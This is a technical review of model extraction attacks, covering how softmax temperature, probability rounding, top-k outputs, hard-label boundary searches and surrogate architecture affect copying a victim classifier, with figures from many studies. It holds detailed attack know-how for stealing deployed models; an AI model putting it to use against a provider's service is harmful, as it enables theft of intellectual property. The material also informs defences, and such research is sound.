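Zhu and colleagues sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to a ResNet-18 victim with 94.97% accuracy and trained a ResNet-18 surrogate at T = 100, which reached 94.11%. Their baseline, an earlier attack called Knockoff Nets that also trains on returned probabilities, reached 91.56% with the same number of queries. Against a larger ResNet-34 victim, their surrogate reached 94.48% and the Knockoff Nets surrogate reached 91.28%.

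Temperature was probably the main difference between the two attacks, but it may not have been the only one. The full attack has four parts. Two are only for attackers without suitable images, and the 94.11% result leaves out a third, which trains on images of varying resolution, so temperature is the only part left. (Adding the third part raised accuracy to 95.48%, slightly above the victim's.) The two attacks also took almost the same time to run, which suggests a similar amount of training. However, the paper doesn't state the optimiser, the learning rate or whether the loss included T², and leaves the detailed settings to its code. A difference in any of these could account for some of the 2.55 points.

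Comparisons within the same attack give better evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with temperature and levelled off above T = 10. This plateau is expected at high temperatures, because once softmax is nearly linear, raising T further has little effect on the relative sizes of the gradients. The plateau also suggests that something in their training compensated for the shrinking gradients, since plain SGD without the loss multiplied by T² would barely have changed the surrogate at T = 100.

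The gain makes sense when the victim puts nearly all its probability on one class, as with the car photograph, because its soft label at T = 1 is then close to a hard label. This could also explain why Shafran and colleagues found soft and hard labels about equally useful on in-distribution images, if they trained their surrogates at T = 1.

### Does a higher temperature just speed up training?

The gradient suggests that a higher temperature speeds up some kinds of learning and slows down others, but people often describe it simply as speeding up training. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report that it "significantly accelerates convergence".

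Suppose the surrogate's logits for the car photograph are (8, 4, 2), so that only the "carrot" logit is wrong. With the T² factor included, the gradient that corrects it is 0.002 at T = 1 and 0.20 at T = 4, almost a hundred times as large.

For a photograph that could easily be a car or a truck, the victim's logits might be (5, 4, −9). If the surrogate outputs (4.4, 4.6, −9), it picks the wrong class. The gradient on "car" is −0.28 at T = 1 and approaches −0.2 at very high temperatures, so temperature makes little difference with three classes, but it makes a large difference with 100. If the other 97 classes are as unlikely as "carrot" and the surrogate matches the victim's logits for them, the gradient at T = 1 is still −0.28, but the high-temperature limit is only −0.006, because the formula divides by the number of classes. At high temperatures, the surrogate therefore learns very slowly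 which of the two likely classes should score higher.

Experiments on ordinary distillation also contradict the claim that a higher temperature simply speeds up training. The researchers own both models in this work, but the surrogate often learns only from the victim's outputs, as in an attack. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40 on image classifiers, with training runs of 32 to 1,024 passes through the data. With SGD, low temperatures did substantially better in short runs, and high temperatures overtook them in longer ones. A simple speed-up should have given high temperatures their biggest advantage in the short runs.

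Some of this may be due to step size. Frank and Davis describe a loss with no T² factor, so high temperatures would have meant much smaller steps under SGD unless they adjusted the learning rate for each temperature. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. AdamW was much less sensitive to temperature, and larger batches, which mean fewer steps per pass, delayed the point at which high temperatures began to do better. Step size alone doesn't explain why high temperatures eventually did better.

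*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports another exception, in experiments that trained surrogates on blends of pairs of images. Surrogates trained at a temperature of 2 reached high accuracy first and remained slightly more accurate throughout. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose from 4 to 10, although the final differences were less than a percentage point. The paper attributes the decline to smoothing that makes the classes harder to tell apart.

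The claim that distillation itself speeds up training has better theoretical support. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves that, for generalised linear models such as logistic regression, SGD eventually finds a good surrogate faster with distillation than without it. The paper argues that distillation speeds up training but doesn't produce a better final model, and its experiments on real data support this. The proof compares distillation with ordinary training, so it doesn't imply that T = 10 is faster than T = 1. It does suggest caution about improvements in "final" accuracy, because a surrogate that scores higher after a fixed number of passes may only be closer to convergence.

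### When a high temperature hurts

Temperature also affects which errors remain when the surrogate can't match everything. Take the ambiguous photograph again, with victim logits of (5, 4, −9), and suppose a small surrogate can produce only one of two outputs:

| Surrogate's logits | Top class | KL divergence at T = 1 | Loss in the high-temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.4, 4.6, −9) | Truck (wrong) | 0.16 | 0.12 |
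| (6, 5, −11) | Car (right) | Almost 0 | 1.00 |

At T = 1, training favours a surrogate output that gets the class right over one that gets it wrong. At very high temperatures it can favour the wrong one, because an error in the logit for "carrot" then adds as much to the loss as an equal error in the logit for "car".

Hinton and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST. For surrogates with at least 300 units in each hidden layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than anything higher or lower.

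Hinton and colleagues suggested that noise in the victim's very low logits might partly explain why ignoring them can help a small surrogate. Ordinary training hardly constrains these logits, because once "carrot" has a probability near zero, lowering its logit from −9 to −11 barely changes the loss. The exact value may be an accident of training, but a high temperature still makes the surrogate copy it. They also recognised that very low logits might carry useful information, and left it to experiments to determine which effect matters more. Their result for small surrogates doesn't show whether the problem was noise or a lack of capacity.

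Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating noise by keeping the surrogate the same and changing the quality of the victim. Using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained one victim fully and stopped another after ten passes, when it was only 53.77% accurate on its own training data. The table gives the surrogate's test accuracy.

| Training temperature | Fully trained victim | Undertrained victim |
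|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not reported | 52.07% |
| 1 | 72.90% | 51.36% |
| 5 | 74.88% | 50.11% |
| 20 | 75.15% | 49.69% |
| Infinite | 75.51% | 49.46% |
| Squared error on logits | 75.54% | 49.20% |

Higher temperatures helped with the good victim and also brought the surrogate's logits closer to the victim's, which should interest an attacker who wants fidelity. With the poor victim, the surrogate's accuracy fell with each increase in temperature above T = 0.5. Temperatures of 1 or below also worked best when Kim and colleagues trained the victim on data with many wrong labels. These results fit the noise explanation, but they don't show that the lowest logits caused the damage, because a poor victim also gets the top class wrong on many inputs.

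Frank and Davis tested whether the probabilities of low-ranked classes contain useful information. They kept the victim's highest softened probabilities and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes, or replaced all the wrong-class probabilities with equal values. At high temperatures the lowest probabilities differed by only about 0.0001, yet surrogates trained on the original probabilities still did better. These small differences therefore carried information, at least for these victims, which had been pretrained on ImageNet and then briefly fine-tuned.

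High temperatures helped less when Frank and Davis fine-tuned the victims for longer, and T = 1 was often best for victims trained from scratch. In both cases the victims' probabilities for wrong classes had become nearly uniform, so a high temperature could reveal little.

High temperatures also hurt on a dataset of car models. Frank and Davis suspected that the victim hadn't learned how the car models related to each other, because ImageNet has only broad vehicle classes such as "pickup". To check, they built two bird datasets of the same size. In one, the classes matched ImageNet's, such as "vulture", and higher temperatures helped. In the other, they split such classes into finer ones, such as "black vulture" and "king vulture", and higher temperatures hurt.

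The result for victims trained from scratch is hard to reconcile with that of Kim and colleagues, who found that high temperatures helped even though their CIFAR-100 victim apparently had no pretraining. Label smoothing may explain why the results differ. It trains a model to spread a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to erase the differences between those classes' probabilities. Frank and Davis used it when fine-tuning their victims, and may also have used it for the victims they trained from scratch. An attacker usually doesn't know how the victim was trained, but can train surrogates at several temperatures and check how well each one matches victim answers held back from training.

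The victim and surrogate don't have to use the same temperature. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) tested victim temperatures from 1 to 9 with surrogate temperatures of 1, 2 and 4. For one pair of ordinary image classifiers, the best combination gave an accuracy 3.32 percentage points higher than the worst. Unequal temperatures change what the surrogate learns. If the attacker softens the car photograph's probabilities to T = 4 and leaves the surrogate at T = 1, a surrogate that matches them perfectly has logits of (2, 1, 0), up to a constant, instead of (8, 4, 0). It predicts the same class as the victim but with much lower confidence.

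For language models, the best training temperature may be 1. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested temperatures from 0.5 to 10 and found that T = 1 worked best at every model size, while temperatures above 3 made results worse, especially for small surrogates. The paper's explanation is that many words can reasonably continue a sentence, so the probabilities at T = 1 already contain the ambiguity the surrogate needs to learn.

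## How much does each level of output detail give away?

Raising the training temperature can only bring out detail that the provider returned. Some services return only the predicted class, and others return every probability to many decimal places. For small models, probabilities can cut the queries needed by a factor of 50 or 100. For deep image classifiers, they usually help much less, and in the newest comparison they made no measurable difference.

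### From a hard label to raw logits

Biswas and colleagues distinguish five kinds of output: the label alone, the label with its probability, the top-k probabilities, the full probability vector and the raw logits. Rounding adds a sixth level. The table shows what an attacker gets at each level for the car photograph, whose logits are (8, 4, 0).

| Output | Answer | What the attacker can work out |
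|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Car | The top class |
| Label with its probability | Car 0.98169 | The margin is between 4.0 and 4.7 |
| Top-2 | Car 0.98169, truck 0.01798 | The runner-up, and a margin of 4 |
| Vector rounded to two decimals | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | The runner-up, and a margin between 3.7 and 4.2 |
| Full vector | 0.98169, 0.01798, 0.00033 | Every difference between logits |
| Logits | 8, 4, 0 | The overall level as well |

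In the second row, the attacker knows that "truck" and "carrot" share the remaining 0.018 but not how they share it. The margin is about 4.0 if "truck" has nearly all of it and 4.7 if they split it equally.

The order of the levels isn't strict. Here the unrounded top-2 answer gives away more than the whole vector rounded to two decimals. Because the three probabilities must add up to 1, the top-2 answer also gives away the probability of "carrot". With 100 classes, it would leave 98 probabilities unknown.

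Logits reveal only one thing that probabilities don't, their overall level, which softmax removes. In practice, their main advantage is precision. If a class's logit is 20 below the top one, two decimals are enough to read it, but the corresponding probability is about 0.000000002, and almost any rounding turns it into zero.

### Why bits per answer don't predict the number of queries

A hard label among K classes carries at most log₂ K bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for 10 classes, 6.6 for 100 and about 10 for 1,000. Biswas and colleagues point out that this bound limits what one answer can carry and does not measure the information needed to recover the parameters. Dividing a model's size by the bound therefore does not show how many queries a copy needs.

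Most labels carry less than the maximum of one bit. On the line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), the earlier logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5 changes its answer from "no" to "yes" at (−0.25, 0). An attacker who knows the answers at both ends can query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Ten labels then locate the change to within 0.001. An attacker who queries random points on the same line needs about 2,000 labels for the same precision, because most of the answers are predictable from earlier ones and so add almost no information.

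The other problem is that a useful copy may need far less information than the victim's weights contain. In *ADS-C*, a study of a defence against distillation, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) trained a ResNet-20 on 50,000 hard labels from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The labels carried at most 166,000 bits in total, less than one bit for each of the ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 parameters, yet the surrogate reached 81.6% accuracy. This was possible because the photographs themselves contain a lot of information and the network's design already suits images.

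### Rounding and withholding probabilities in small models

Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding a softmax regression's output probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. At the time, BigML rounded to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

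Rounding did more to protect some decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs into final groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same label and confidence. The attacker uses the confidence to identify which leaf an input reached, then varies one feature at a time to find where the leaf changes. Rounding makes different leaves look the same. For most of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, but two trees required rounding to two decimals. Rounding the confidences didn't protect trees that predict a number, because every leaf predicted a different number.

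A provider can also withhold the probabilities and return only the predicted label. The attacker then has to search for the decision boundary, where the label changes. For the logistic regression above, the first search found a boundary point at (−0.25, 0), and a second search, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), found one at (0, 0.5). Since w·x + b is zero at both points, w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b. The bias must be positive because the victim predicts "yes" at (0, 0). This gives the attacker the parameters up to scale, using a little over 20 labels instead of the three probabilities needed before.

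An attacker who sees only labels can't recover the scale of the parameters, however many labels they collect, because multiplying all the parameters by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. Temperature also rescales the logits, so the attacker can't detect the served temperature, and changing it doesn't affect the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of line search, published by Lowd and Meek in 2005, and a method they called adaptive retraining. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a surrogate on a first batch of labels, then queries points near the surrogate's decision boundary, where it is least certain. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* relates this to active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. The table gives average numbers of queries.

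| Victim | Queries with probabilities | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, adaptive retraining | 41 | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, line search | 41 | 2,050 | Not stated |
| Softmax regression | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data |

When the models returned probabilities, the attacks on the logistic and softmax regressions were 100% accurate on the tested inputs, and the attack on the neural network was over 99.9% accurate.

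Extraction stayed cheap even when withholding probabilities raised its cost a hundredfold. At Google's old minimum price, copying a softmax regression would have cost about 13 cents with probabilities and $13 without them. Copying the neural network from labels would have cost $54. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the neural-network attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions, but someone trying to evade a fraud detector might still spend that much.

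### Top-k output and rounding in image classifiers

An attacker copying a deep image classifier needs thousands of queries even with full probability vectors, so the relevant comparison is usually the surrogate's accuracy after a fixed number of queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) made this comparison for a victim model with 256 classes. It reports results as percentages of the "original performance", which apparently means the accuracy of a surrogate trained on full vectors.

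| Output | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Hard label | 76–84% |
| Top-2 | 91% |
| Top-5 | 96% |
| Full vector rounded to two decimals | 99% |

The first few probabilities gave most of the benefit. Going from one label to two probabilities recovered roughly half or more of the loss, while the 251 classes below the top five accounted for only 4%. Rounding to two decimals probably had so little effect because it leaves the larger probabilities almost unchanged, and those matter most when training a surrogate at T = 1.

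*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) ran the same attack with full probability vectors and with labels alone. Withholding the probabilities had little or no effect when the victims were classifiers of retinal scans, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. These victims have far fewer classes than the one with 256, so the attacker has fewer wrong classes to learn about.

According to the same study, extraction should work less well against commercial services, which often return only top-k output. Clarifai returned the top 10 classes, and Google Cloud Vision up to 20 out of more than 10,000. This seems plausible with so many classes, but the top-5 result above suggests the loss could be modest. Language-model services also limit how many tokens they return scores for, and their vocabularies are much larger.

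Attackers can estimate the probabilities that a provider leaves out. *ES Attack* (2020), which describes an attack that needs no real images, divides the missing probability evenly among the omitted classes. If a service with six classes returns only 0.5 and 0.3, the attacker gives each of the other four 0.05. When the attacker did this, returning only the top class and its probability lowered the surrogate's best accuracy by 2.86% on average. Accuracy fell only on CIFAR-10, and it rose on MNIST and KMNIST. The even split may have helped on those two datasets by removing noise from the victim's lower probabilities, but the experiment didn't test that.

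In the newest comparison, Ullah and Khojasteh queried each victim once for each of the 50,000 images in its training set. They trained one set of surrogates on full probability vectors at T = 1 and another on hard labels, repeating each run three times. The figures are average accuracies with standard deviations.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate with full vectors | Surrogate with hard labels |
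|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% ± 0.43 | 81.55% ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% ± 0.37 | 47.01% ± 0.64 |

The differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, this result is hard to attribute to having too few classes, since there are 99 wrong classes to rank.

### Why a full vector may carry little

Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the result to the victims' confidence. For each victim, they measured the total probability on classes other than the top one and the gap between the two highest logits. Their third victim was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

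| Victim | Median top probability | Median non-target mass | Margin at 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Over 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 3.9, 14.4, 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 1.1, 8.3, 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.7, 5.5, 15.0 |

On a typical CIFAR-10 image, the nine wrong classes together get less than one millionth of the probability. Rounded to four decimals, the output is 1.0000 for the top class and 0.0000 for the rest, which is the same as a hard label. Even without rounding, training a copy on these probabilities at T = 1 gives almost the same gradient as training on the hard label, because the two targets differ by less than one millionth in any class.

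Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, but its victim model was more confident than the CIFAR-100 one. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on the model's quality rather than the number of classes, so commercial models are likely to be highly confident too. Three models are too few to establish this, especially as only the Tiny-ImageNet victim had been pretrained.

Margins also vary widely around these medians. At two decimals, the runner-up has a nonzero probability whenever the margin is below about 5.3. This would be true of just under half of the CIFAR-100 answers, and of between a tenth and a half of the answers from the other two victims. On these inputs, the attacker learns more from a vector than from a label.

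However, a surrogate may not learn the most from ambiguous inputs, although Ullah and Khojasteh expected such images to reveal the most about how the classes relate. Their basic defence reduced the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 29.95%. When they also heavily distorted the victim's answers to the most ambiguous images, the surrogate's accuracy fell no lower than 29.15%. When they distorted answers to randomly chosen images instead, it fell to 25.9%, with a similar loss in the victim's own accuracy.

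The experiment probably understated how useful full vectors can be, because the attacker queried the victim's own training images, and classifiers tend to be most confident on the images they were trained on. Orekondy and colleagues mostly used unrelated photographs, on which a victim is more likely to divide its probability between classes. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

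Second, the experiment trained its surrogates only at T = 1. A non-target mass of 0.0000008 barely affects the loss at that temperature, but exact probabilities still contain every difference between the logits. With a margin of 14.4, the runner-up's probability is about 0.0000006 at T = 1, but at a training temperature of 10 the runner-up is about 0.24 times as probable as the top class. Zhu and colleagues' surrogates, trained at T = 100, suggest that these differences can be useful. So the experiment shows that the vectors carried little that an attacker training at T = 1 could use, not that they carried little information.

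### How rounding interacts with the served temperature

Once rounding has reduced the probability of "carrot" to 0.00, no training temperature can recover the original value. The served temperature is applied before rounding, so raising it can lift a class's probability above the cutoff.

The following figures are calculated from the car photograph example, not measured in an experiment. The provider divides the logits (8, 4, 0) by the temperature T, applies softmax, and rounds the probabilities to two decimals. The attacker knows T and estimates each difference between logits as T × ln(pᵢ/pⱼ). The ranges in brackets cover every difference that could have produced the same rounded probabilities.

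| Served T | Returned probabilities | Car minus truck (true value 4) | Car minus carrot (true value 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 3.9 (3.7 to 4.2) | Unknown, but above 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 4.0 (3.9 to 4.1) | 7.5 (7.1 to 8.1) |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 4.1 (4.0 to 4.2) | 8.0 (7.8 to 8.3) |
| 16 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 3.9 (3.4 to 4.3) | 8.3 (7.8 to 8.8) |

At T = 1, the attacker cannot recover the third logit. At T = 4, the attacker recovers both logit differences almost exactly with the same rounding. To reveal "carrot" as accurately at T = 1, the provider would have to return four decimals.

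Raising the temperature further makes the estimates worse again. If rounding changes each probability by at most δ, the error in the estimated difference is at most about

T × δ × (1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ)

At a low temperature, 1/pⱼ is very large for an unlikely class, so the error is large. At a high temperature, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, so the error grows in proportion to T. For the difference between "car" and "carrot", the error is smallest near T = 5. With more classes, the high-temperature error becomes a problem at a lower T. A victim with 1,000 classes at a very high temperature would give each class a probability of about 0.001, and rounding to two decimals would make every probability zero.

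For the typical CIFAR-10 answer, a served temperature of 4 reduces the margin from 14.4 to 3.6 and gives the runner-up a probability between 0.022 and 0.027. That probability would be visible at two decimals, whereas at T = 1 it would round to zero even at four. Rounding therefore protects much less at a moderately raised temperature, provided that the victim's lower logits contain something worth learning.

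If the provider keeps T secret, the attacker can recover the differences between logits only up to an unknown common factor, as with the logistic regression served at an undisclosed temperature. The attacker can try different training temperatures to compensate for the unknown scale.

### Copying a network from hard labels

Withholding probabilities doesn't prevent extraction, as the surrogates trained on hard labels show. Since 2024, cryptanalysts have also tried to recover a network's weights from labels alone. They again look for the kinks where a ReLU switches on or off, but without logits they can't measure the slope directly, so they follow the decision boundary. In a ReLU network the boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a hidden unit switches. Each bend constrains that unit's weights, and several bends from the same unit determine them up to scale and sign. The attacker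 then has to find the sign to know which side of the kink the unit is active on.

Recovering the sign was the main obstacle. The first hard-label attack, in 2024, needed exponentially many steps. Carlini and others presented a much faster method in 2025. It follows the boundary from each bend and measures the distance until a later unit switches. But this takes many precise measurements, and when they tested it on trained networks, they read some of the information from inside the victim network.

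*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gives a method for finding the sign without further queries. The method compares the angles between a unit's recovered weights and the two pieces of boundary that meet at each bend. These angles vary more on the side where the unit is active, so about 50 bends are usually enough to tell the two sides apart. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, excluding units that were always on or always off.

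Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack using only labels. Their victims were fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Every copy agreed with its victim on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. This is the first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks, but the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could send any numbers as input, including ones that no image would contain, and relied on the victim computing with high precision. Agreement on random inputs also doesn't measure how often the copies agree with their victims on images of digits or clothes.

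The attack by Biswas and colleagues is less clearly a hard-label attack. It targets a victim that returns only labels, but its code reads the victim's logits, gradients, hidden activations and true weights at various stages, and uses the true weights to decide which recovered directions to keep. On one small network, the attack recovered 142 of 256 weight directions when it could read the difference between the top logits, and only 24 when it couldn't. Even with access to the victim's internals, its CIFAR-10 copies reached only 56% and 58% agreement. Ullah and Khojasteh trained an ordinary surrogate on 50,000 hard labels, without any such access, and it reached 81.6% accuracy on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the victims were different networks and accuracy is not the same measure as agreement.

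## How do feedforward and convolutional architectures affect the copy?

The outcome of an attack may depend on the victim's architecture, on the surrogate's, and on whether the two match. Experiments often change two of these at once. If a researcher replaces a ResNet-18 victim with a ResNet-34 and keeps a ResNet-18 surrogate, the victim gets larger and the models also stop matching, so either change could explain a worse copy. (ResNets are a common family of image classifiers, and the number counts their layers.)

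The networks in this section are all feedforward, meaning data passes from input to output without looping back. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, applying the same few weights at every position.

### Convolutional surrogates need fewer images

A 2018 Japanese conference paper by Okada and Hasegawa is the first known to use softmax temperature to extract these networks. The figures here come from a summary of it in *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara, 2020). On MNIST, a fully connected surrogate passed 90% accuracy with 684 training images, and a convolutional one did so with 171. With more data, Okada and Hasegawa also obtained a surrogate more accurate than its victim.

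The fourfold reduction in images is probably approximate. Since 684 is exactly four times 171, Okada and Hasegawa may have tested numbers of images that doubled each time. If so, the fully connected surrogate could have crossed 90% anywhere between 342 and 684 images, and the convolutional one between about 86 and 171. The true ratio could be anything from two to eight.

We would expect this saving because convolution reuses weights. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a fully connected layer of 200 units has 156,800 weights, each tied to one pixel. A fully connected surrogate trained on a stroke on the left of an image therefore learns little about the same stroke on the right. A convolutional layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has only 288 weights, and what a filter learns in one part of the image applies to every other part.

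The experiment is weaker evidence about extraction than it looks. *Accuracy evaluation of Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara, 2019) reports that Okada and Hasegawa attacked both fully connected and convolutional victims, but neither summary states which victim each surrogate copied. Takemura and colleagues adopted the same experimental setting and trained their surrogates on true labels before using the victim's softened outputs. If Okada and Hasegawa did this too, the convolutional network might have needed fewer images even without a victim to copy.

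### Does it help to match the victim's architecture?

Takemura et al. describe conflicting findings on whether a surrogate should have the same architecture as the victim. They say that Juuti et al. and Pal et al. found that a surrogate is generally more accurate when the architectures match, though Pal et al. apparently allowed for exceptions when a more complicated surrogate underfits or overfits. Okada and Hasegawa, a study of language models, and Takemura et al.'s own work on recurrent networks all found that a more capable surrogate did better.

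The first of these studies doesn't really support matching the victim's architecture. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) trained MNIST victims with five architectures and attacked each with surrogates of all five, repeating every attack ten times. It measured how often the surrogate agreed with the victim on test images. It also measured transfer, which is how often adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) made with the surrogate fooled the victim.

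The surrogate that agreed most with the victim was almost always at least as complex as the victim, whether or not their architectures matched. Simpler surrogates agreed significantly less, and some agreed less at the end of the attack than at the start.

Matching the copy's architecture to the victim's affected how well adversarial examples transferred. The table gives the share of these examples that fooled each victim. The last column is calculated from the relative changes that Juuti and colleagues report.

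| Victim | Parameters | Matching surrogate | Best non-matching surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 7,851 | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 159,011 | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| The same, after one convolutional layer | 1,090,171 | 78.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, after two convolutional layers | 486,011 | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| The same, after three convolutional layers | 488,571 | 15.5% | 16.8% |

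Adversarial examples transferred less well for 19 of the 20 non-matching pairs than for the matching pair. Juuti and colleagues call all 19 decreases significant, although two were under 1%. The other 17 were between 24% and 85%. A likely reason is that adversarial examples exploit fine details of how a network responds to small changes, and networks with the same structure share more of those details.

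Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things. Someone who wants a working classifier can use any sufficiently capable surrogate, while someone planning to fool the victim has good reason to find out its architecture. In the same study, the benefit of soft labels also depended on the goal. With 50 images per class, probabilities raised agreement by at most three percentage points over labels alone. But the share of adversarial examples that made the victim choose a particular wrong class rose from 16% to 20% on MNIST, and from 25% to 35% on traffic signs.

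Later studies mostly support the view that matching the victim's architecture adds little to accuracy or agreement. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (2024) ran the Knockoff Nets attack with 60,000 queries, holding the input size constant. A ResNet-101 surrogate did at least as well as one with the victim's architecture. The paper concludes that the choice of architecture becomes insignificant once the surrogate is complex enough.

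*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) tested smaller differences. In split federated learning, clients run the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest, which the attacker wants to copy. The victim was a VGG-11, an older convolutional classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The surrogates had one fully connected layer more or fewer than the server's part, or twice or half as many channels. For most attacks this made little difference, and the longer or wider surrogates sometimes had better accuracy and fidelity than an exact match. However, an attack based on gradients worked much better with the same architecture. This matters less for an ordinary prediction service, which doesn't return gradients.

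In the newest comparison, *Caliber* copied a ResNet-110 before applying its defence, using 25,000 images that were not in the victim's training data. The victim was 64.0% accurate on CIFAR-100. A surrogate with the same architecture reached 61.0%, a VGG-16 60.1% and a ResNet-56 59.7%. The 0.9-point lead over the VGG-16 could easily be chance, because a separate run with a ResNet-110 surrogate gave 60.5%.

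Even a high-fidelity surrogate whose architecture matches its victim's may behave differently on particular inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) studied surrogates with architectures well aligned with their victims'. It randomly switched off parts of each surrogate to sample from its "Rashomon set", the other models that perform about equally well but give different answers to some inputs. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the surrogate agreed strongly with the victim overall, but the sampled models still varied considerably in their predictions. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to use the surrogate to predict the victim's answer to one particular X-ray.

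### Capacity, fit to images or pretraining?

A more capable surrogate might do better because it can represent more complicated functions, because its structure suits images, or because it was pretrained on other images. Most experiments do not separate these explanations.

Juuti and colleagues favour high-capacity surrogates, citing a result from statistical learning theory that a classifier with too low a VC dimension cannot perfectly reproduce a more complex one. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way.) This explains why the simplest surrogate fails. It has only an output layer, so its boundary between any two classes is flat and can't match a curved one, however many queries the attacker makes.

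Capacity, at least as measured by parameter count, explains less about the larger networks. The network with one convolutional layer has more than twice as many parameters as the networks with two or three, because its fully connected layer receives a larger input. Yet as a surrogate, it agreed with the two- and three-layer victims significantly less than surrogates with the same architecture as the victim did. The number of convolutional layers seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Convolutional layers also add depth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of a better fit to images.

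*Caliber* comes closer to isolating the effect of size. All three surrogates were convolutional and trained from scratch, so neither pretraining nor a basic difference in suitability for images can explain their results. The VGG-16 was about eight times larger than the ResNet-110 and did no better. Once a surrogate has a suitable structure and enough capacity, making it larger may therefore not improve the copy.

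The capacity a copy needs also depends on whether the attacker wants accuracy or fidelity. For victims trained on graph data, *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* found that compact surrogates often matched the victim's accuracy with far fewer parameters than GPS, a more elaborate architecture, but GPS reproduced the victim's decisions better. This fits the earlier point that a high-fidelity copy must also reproduce the victim's mistakes, although image classifiers might behave differently.

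Pretraining is the hardest explanation to assess. Juuti and colleagues trained every model from scratch, but they note that other attacks on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 started both the victim and the surrogate from ImageNet classifiers. Two such models share features before the first query, which should make copying easier. This may partly explain the ResNet-101 result, since Knockoff Nets normally starts from pretrained weights. Testing this would require training the same surrogate with and without pretraining on the same set of victim answers.

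It is also uncertain how far laboratory results on architecture apply to commercial services. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, 2023) examines how surrogate design, attack strategies and training techniques affect attacks on real platforms, and reports that many of its findings challenge earlier results.

### Are larger victims harder to copy?

Zhu and colleagues ran the same attacks against ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 victims, always with a ResNet-18 surrogate. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy, with the victims' accuracy in the first row. Each attack used the same number of queries against both victims.

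| Attack and its queries | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 victim | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 victim | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 victim | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 94.97% | 95.94% | 77.33% | 81.88% |
| Zhu and colleagues, images from the victim's task | 95.48% | 95.62% | 78.37% | 79.16% |
| Zhu and colleagues, public photographs | 94.37% | 94.01% | 72.31% | 72.34% |
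| Marich, actively selected images | 90.66% | 88.85% | 69.49% | 69.98% |
| SPSG, altered images | 88.07% | 85.47% | 62.37% | 57.80% |
| CloudLeak, altered images | 87.65% | 85.48% | 53.89% | 48.82% |
| IDEAL, generated images | 65.22% | 62.26% | 19.13% | 17.10% |
| Truong and colleagues, generated images | 40.61% | 31.18% | 7.27% | 5.29% |

Most surrogates did worse against the larger victim, even though it was more accurate and so gave better labels. Attackers who queried it with images from its own task lost nothing, while those who used altered or generated images generally lost several points. This may be because both victims produce similar outputs for ordinary photographs, which they usually classify correctly, but the larger one behaves in more complicated ways on strange inputs. The few gains on CIFAR-100 are mostly within the variation between runs.

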